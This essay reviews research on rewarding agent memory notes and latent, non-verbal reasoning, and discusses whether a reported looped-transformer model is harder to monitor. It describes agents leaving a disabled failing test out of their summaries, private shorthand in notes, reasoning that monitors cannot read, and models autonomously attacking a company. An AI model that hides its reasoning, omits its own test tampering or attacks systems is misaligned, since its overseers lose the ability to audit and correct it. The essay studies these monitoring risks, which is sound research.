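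Some conclusions about chains of thought probably also apply to notes, though researchers have not tested this directly. A model can often drop a remark from its chain of thought and still reach the answer. But if a note is the only link to earlier work, dropping a necessary fact lowers the reward, so training on later success should teach the model to keep such facts. It does not similarly encourage the model to keep information that only a person would want. Suppose an agent disables a failing test and then summarizes its work. If the next step can finish without knowing about the test, leaving it out of the summary does not lower the reward and saves space.

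The reward also doesn't require plain English. In MemAgent, MEM1 and Composer, the same model writes and reads the notes, so a shorthand that only the model understands could earn as much reward as a clear note, or more under a strict length limit. A new code is harder to establish when the reader is frozen, as in Hy-Memory, because the reader can't learn it. But the loan experiment shows that a writer can still influence a frozen reader through signals that the reader already responds to.

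Rewarding summaries for completeness might help. *SUMONE* (2026) hides parts of an agent's history and rewards a summary when a frozen model can reconstruct those parts from the summary. Applied Compute, an AI company, rewards summaries when a base model can use them to answer questions about the original document. Both methods reward information that another model can extract, which is closer to rewarding readability than rewarding success on the agent's own task would be. They could also favour information that a developer wants to exclude. In the loan task, for example, a summary that revealed nationality would help a model reconstruct the application.

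Researchers could test how reward affects notes with a control from *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026), in which an agent keeps its memory in files. The control keeps the same rewards but does not train the agent on any response that opens a memory file. Human readers and a model from outside the training could then compare this agent's notes with those of a normally trained agent, which would show what direct reward adds. Reward would still have some influence on the control agent's notes, because training on its other responses can change how it writes them.

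## Rewards on reasoning that is not in words

Latent reasoning takes place in vectors, which people can't read as they can a memory note. Researchers have found ways to train these vectors with rewards, and this has made some small models more accurate. But even when rewards can train the vectors, the model may not use them, and people may not be able to interpret them. In one chess experiment, a model made almost as many legal moves when random numbers replaced its latent vectors.

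### Feeding a vector back instead of a word

To write a token, a model computes a hidden state (a list of several thousand numbers) and converts it into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one token and feeds its embedding, the vector that represents it, back into the network's first layer.

Coconut, a method from 2024, skips choosing a token. It feeds the model's hidden state back in as the next input and repeats this for several steps before the model writes anything. Each vector fed back this way is a latent thought. Coconut's developers suggested that a latent thought could carry several possible next steps at once, because the model doesn't have to commit to one of them. Other methods feed back a weighted blend of several tokens' embeddings, like the blends in Gumbel-Softmax.

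Skipping the choice also removes the randomness that standard reinforcement learning relies on. The score-function estimator works by making some sampled reasoning more likely than other sampled reasoning, but here nothing is random until the model starts to write. If a developer collects 16 attempts at the same problem, the model computes the same opening thoughts each time and only the words after them differ, so GRPO can compare only the words.

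*The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) cites two disappointing results. Enes Özeren and Matthias Aßenmacher applied GRPO to a Coconut-style model and saw no improvement. The developers of Ouro, a looped language model, also saw no significant gain, which they attributed partly to software that couldn't handle a varying number of loops.

The gradient can still pass back through the vectors, but training can test a substantially different thought only if the thoughts vary between attempts.

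### Adding noise and averaging several answers

SofT-GRPO, a method Zhi Zheng and Wee Sun Lee published in 2025, adds Gumbel noise to the model's score for each token before blending the token embeddings into a thought. The same prompt then produces different thoughts, and the gradient can pass through each blend to the token scores.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Thought Credit*, use the same kind of noise. They compute each step of a thought as

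$$q=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{\ell+g}{\tau}\right),\qquad z=\frac{\sum_v q(v)\,E_v}{\lVert q\rVert},$$

where $\ell$ contains the model's scores for all tokens, $g$ is the noise, $\tau$ is the temperature and $E_v$ is the embedding of token $v$. The result, $z$, is the next input.

The answers are also noisy, so a better thought does not always get a higher reward. Suppose one thought leads to a correct answer 80% of the time and another 40% of the time. If the model writes one answer after each, the better thought gets the higher reward in only 48% of comparisons. The rewards are equal in 44%, and the worse thought gets the higher reward in 8%.

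Latent Thought Credit (LTC) therefore holds each thought fixed, samples $M$ answers after it and averages their rewards:

$$\hat\mu_i=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}r_{ij}.$$

With four answers per thought, the better thought in this example wins 81% of comparisons, ties 14% and loses 5%. A thought's advantage depends on the average reward of its answers, while each answer's advantage depends on its own reward. Another training term teaches the model to reproduce its better thoughts without the noise.

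Zhao and colleagues usually sampled two thoughts per problem and four answers per thought. They trained two Qwen models and tested them on mathematics and science questions. The table gives average accuracy over five test sets.

| Method | Form of reasoning | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Words | 68.5% | 68.5% |
| GRPO with several answers per chain of thought | Words | 68.6% | 71.6% |
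| HRPO, an earlier method | Partly latent | 69.3% | 74.1% |
| LTC | Latent | 70.2% | 75.3% |

LTC has the highest average for both models, but its lead over HRPO is only about one point. With the 7-billion-parameter model, LTC leads ordinary GRPO by 6.8 points, but 4.3 of those points come from one test, a set of science questions called ARC-Challenge. The GRPO result on that test is odd, because the larger model scored 61% while the smaller one scored 82%.

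The ablations are more informative about why the method works. Without the noise, the smaller model's accuracy fell by 2.1 points on GSM8K and 1.7 points on harder mathematics problems. With two thoughts per problem, increasing the number of answers per thought from one to four raised GSM8K accuracy from 82.3% to 84.5%, and increasing it to eight added almost nothing more. With eight answers in total, two thoughts with four answers each did better than four thoughts with two each. So the remedies appear to give latent thoughts a usable training signal.

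### A chess model with four silent thoughts

Kshirsagar used chess to study more closely what reinforcement learning changes. The study began with Qwen3-14B, an open model, and 12,002 chess positions, each with a written explanation and the best move according to Stockfish, a strong chess program. Kshirsagar first trained the model to imitate the explanations, then replaced them with latent thoughts one section at a time, using two thoughts per section. The model gave a legal move in 48% of test positions with four thoughts and 19% with six, so Kshirsagar continued with four.

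Reinforcement learning then ran for 150 steps. An illegal move or a false claim of checkmate scored −1. A legal move scored between 0 and 1, depending on how much worse it was than Stockfish's choice. A move half a pawn worse, for example, scored about 0.66. The gradient reached only the words the model wrote after its thoughts, not the thoughts themselves.

In a second run, gradients from the reward could reach the thoughts. At each of the four positions, the program took the model's 20 most likely tokens, added Gumbel noise to their scores and fed back the embedding of the token with the highest result. The gradient passed through the soft weights behind that choice, as in the straight-through estimator. The amount of noise was hard to set because the model made nearly the same choices every time with too little, and its output became incoherent with a lot of noise spread over the whole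 vocabulary.

The table shows results on 100 test positions. The last column gives legal moves as a share of the positions where the model did not wrongly claim checkmate.

| Model | Legal moves | False checkmates | Legal share of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, imitation only | 38 | 28 | 53% |
| Written reasoning, after reinforcement learning | 52 | 0 | 52% |
| Latent thoughts, imitation only | 48 | 19 | 59% |
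| Latent thoughts, after reinforcement learning | 61 | 0 | 61% |
| Gumbel thoughts, at the start | 44 | 26 | 59% |
| Gumbel thoughts, after reinforcement learning | 50 | 15 | 59% |

The model's share of legal moves rose by 13 percentage points when the reward had no path into its thoughts, and by only 6 when it had one. The model did not become a stronger player in either run, since it matched Stockfish's first choice in about 10% of positions throughout.

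The last column suggests that the model hardly became better at finding legal moves either. Most of the gain may have come from naming a move in positions where it used to claim checkmate. Those positions may have been harder than average, so some real improvement is possible. But a model can learn to stop making a particular false claim without reasoning any more carefully about the board.

The Gumbel run doesn't show that a gradient path is harmful, because it also changed the thoughts from hidden states, which the model had learned to use, to single-token embeddings, which it had not. The straight-through gradient is also biased. Kshirsagar says we can't tell from the result whether the thoughts lack useful content or the method is harder to train.

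### Replacing the thoughts

To test whether the thoughts affected the model's moves, Kshirsagar replaced or removed them and counted legal moves again. Kshirsagar ran these tests on the model with ordinary latent thoughts, before and after reinforcement learning.

| What filled the four positions | Before, 100 positions | After, 100 positions | After, 1,000 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own thoughts | 48% | 58% | 56.7% |
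| One average vector, the same for every board | 48% | 58% | 56.5% |
| Random vectors of the usual size | 48% | 60% | 55.5% |
| Nothing (positions removed) | 44% | 57% | 54.7% |
| Padding tokens | 39% | 53% | 46.1% |
| Zeros | 1% | 9% | 11.3% |

The trained model's 58% differs from its earlier 61% because of small numerical differences between runs. An average vector worked as well as the model's own thoughts, even though it contains no information about the particular board. Removing the thoughts lowered the score by only 2 percentage points in the larger test.

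The collapse with zeros is weak evidence that the thoughts were essential, because it is better explained by the strange input than by any lost information. The model had never received an all-zero input, and in the larger test only 19% of its outputs had the required format. Padding tokens caused trouble for a similar reason, because the model had learned to ignore them.

The thoughts also barely changed from one board to another. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction, was 0.992 both before and after reinforcement learning. Vectors this similar can still differ by about 13% of their length, and those differences could hold information about the board. Replacing the thoughts with their average vector removed those differences, but the rate of legal moves stayed the same.

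Kshirsagar concludes that reinforcement learning improved the model through its weights and made it more robust to damaged thoughts. The first conclusion fits the tests well, but the second depends on how robustness is measured. When the thoughts were replaced with zeros, the trained model kept a larger share of its legal moves (9 of 58, compared with 1 of 48 for the untrained model), but it also lost slightly more of them (49, compared with 47). Each model also had only one training run.

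The study illustrates a general limit of pathwise gradients. If changing a thought doesn't change the probability of the answer, the gradient for that thought is zero, so the reward provides no signal for making it more informative. Pathwise gradients can improve a thought that already affects the answer, but they don't force the model to depend on it. If the model does come to depend on the thought, only that same network has to be able to read it. A task that the model couldn't solve in a single forward pass would better test whether rewards can produce useful latent reasoning.

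### How researchers read a latent thought

One approach is to decode the vector into words. The logit lens applies the model's output layer to an intermediate vector and lists the tokens with the highest scores. Anthropic's J-lens first converts the vector into the form that the final layer uses. Kshirsagar tested both tools on written chess reasoning, where the decoded word can be checked against the text that soon follows. At one layer, the J-lens identified the next chess piece about 94% of the time, while the logit lens almost never did. On the latent thoughts, the J-lens produced mostly incoherent output that looked similar for every board.

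The check on written text makes this blank result more credible, but it can't prove the thoughts were empty. They could hold information in a form the J-lens does not translate. Even in ordinary text, neither tool could detect "rook", because the model splits that word into several tokens. A list of single tokens is also a poor way to express a plan or a relation between several pieces.

Probes can be used on reasoning that isn't in words. If a probe can predict from a latent thought whether the king is in check, the thought contains that information, but the model may never use it. The researcher also has to choose the property in advance, so a probe for check wouldn't reveal a plan to sacrifice the queen.

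Replacing or deleting a thought tests whether the model uses it, but researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from similar results. Switch, a latent-reasoning model for mathematics, showed the same ordering of effects as the chess model. On problems it had solved with latent reasoning, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.3% when researchers replaced its latent thoughts with zeros, to 81% when they skipped the latent step, and to 90.5% when they used random vectors. Its developers took this as evidence that the latent step helps the model solve problems, whereas Kshirsagar took the chess results as evidence that thought content doesn't matter.

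The two models may simply differ, since random vectors lowered Switch's score by 9.5 points and had no clear effect on the chess model. The Switch researchers also tested only problems the model had already solved, so changing its answers could only lower the score. A cleaner test would insert a thought the model had computed for a different problem. The input would then look normal, and if the model began to answer the other problem, the thought must have carried information about it.

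Other studies that Kshirsagar cites also disagree. One calls Coconut's latent thoughts "uninterpretable placeholders". Another, on larger models, reports that the thoughts carry compressed information about the reasoning steps they replace, and that the earliest ones matter most. A third found an orderly cycle of storing and calculating in the CODI model, but later researchers found the same cycle in comparison models that had no latent reasoning of that kind. Such a pattern is therefore weak evidence that a model is reasoning in its vectors.

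### Which words depend on the hidden states

Researchers can also measure how strongly each written word depends on earlier vectors. Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GradCuit*, did this while using rewards to improve latent states for one problem at a time. Their method leaves the model's weights unchanged. It inserts a short phrase, "Let's think about this problem and solve it step by step", and takes the hidden states for that phrase halfway up the network. The model writes a solution and grades its own answer. The program then adjusts the hidden states in the direction

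$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}R\,\nabla_{h}\log\pi(x_t\mid x_{<t},h,c),$$

where $c$ is the problem, $h$ the hidden states, $x_t$ the $t$-th token of the solution and $R$ the reward. Every written token contributes, because every token can draw on the hidden states through attention.

Across five models, three test sets and two answer formats, accuracy averaged 64.5%, 6.6 points higher than with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. Only part of the gain came from the reward. In the main answer format, average accuracy was 60.5% without the phrase, 62.0% with it, 64.2% when the program moved the hidden states in random directions and 66.6% when it used the reward to choose the directions.

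On all three test sets, the gradients in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model were strongest for connecting words such as "because", "therefore", "then" and "however". Yu and colleagues conclude that the latent states mainly influence how the model links and advances its steps.

A simpler possible explanation is that the model is less certain of a connecting word than of a digit it has just calculated, because several connecting words are often acceptable. The gradient of a token's log-probability depends partly on this certainty. With respect to the token's own score, the gradient is $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability, so it is 0.01 for a token with a probability of 0.99 and 0.7 for one with a probability of 0.3. Comparing connectors with other tokens of equal probability would help to separate the two explanations.

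The finding shows that latent and written reasoning can operate together, though it doesn't show what the hidden states mean. In one example, the method changed a wrong answer of 20 to the correct 17. The solution remained in ordinary English, and someone who read only the solution would not see the adjustment that had changed it.

### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

These experiments use small models, so the debate over Astra matters more for current practice. The technology publication The Information first reported that Astra used recurrent depth. Hashim quotes Greenblatt as writing that this, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

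OpenAI disputed the alarm without publishing the design. Its researchers said they had limited the looping, which implies that Astra uses some. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, promised more details later, according to Kahn. He also said that monitoring could become harder even without changes in architecture. In December, draganover still described the looped design only as reported.

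OpenAI has confirmed that Astra is harder to monitor. According to a system card passage quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than earlier models' chains of thought. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper in which Korbak and colleagues asked developers to report such changes.

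Raschka (2026) examines the looped design in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*. A Chinese edition of the article, 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, summarizes him as saying that looping did not cause the decline. He thinks a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs to write out less reasoning. In the earlier GPT-5.6 family, for example, Luna used 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody concluded that Sol was harder to interpret.

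This may explain why Astra's reasoning is shorter, but it doesn't fully explain why the reasoning is less informative about misbehaviour, since a short chain of thought can still mention a hack. Raschka's argument that no evidence links the decline to looping is stronger. Such evidence would require comparing two versions of the same model, one with loops and one without.

The amount of looping also matters. Pachocki said that the computational depth of current leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, according to 华尔街见闻. Depth here is the number of steps a model must carry out in sequence within a forward pass. If a network has 100 layers and runs them all twice, it can do 200 such steps before it has to write a token. If the same network fed back 1,000 latent thoughts, as Coconut does, it could do about 100,000. A modest amount of looping therefore allows far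 fewer sequential steps than a long chain of latent thoughts. Critics told Kahn, however, that they feared other companies would copy the technique and extend it until the reasoning became completely opaque.

Those critics also said a company could lose a way to investigate what its models had done. In July 2026, several OpenAI models autonomously attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened.

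### Better base models need less writing

Models may come to do more unwritten reasoning even if companies never use loops or latent thoughts. A base model is a model that has learned only to predict text, before any reinforcement learning. Developers measure its skill by its perplexity on $N$ tokens of text that it has not seen:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log\pi(w_t\mid w_{<t})\right).$$

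OpenAI and draganover link better text prediction to better reasoning without a chain of thought. They measure text prediction by perplexity, where lower is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8.

How base models learn suggests a reason for the link. Suppose a textbook contains "17 × 24 = 408" without showing the working. To predict "408" from the preceding text, the model has to do the multiplication inside the network. The gradient from that prediction passes back through every layer, so ordinary text prediction already trains unwritten computation directly. A rule against grading the chain of thought does not affect this part of training.

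A correlation between models can't show how much of the improvement comes from better prediction, because newer models also differ in size, data and design. To isolate the effect of architecture, a company could train a looped model and an ordinary one to the same perplexity and compare the hardest problems each can solve without writing out its reasoning. It could then give both the same reinforcement learning and check how often each model's chain of thought revealed a hack.
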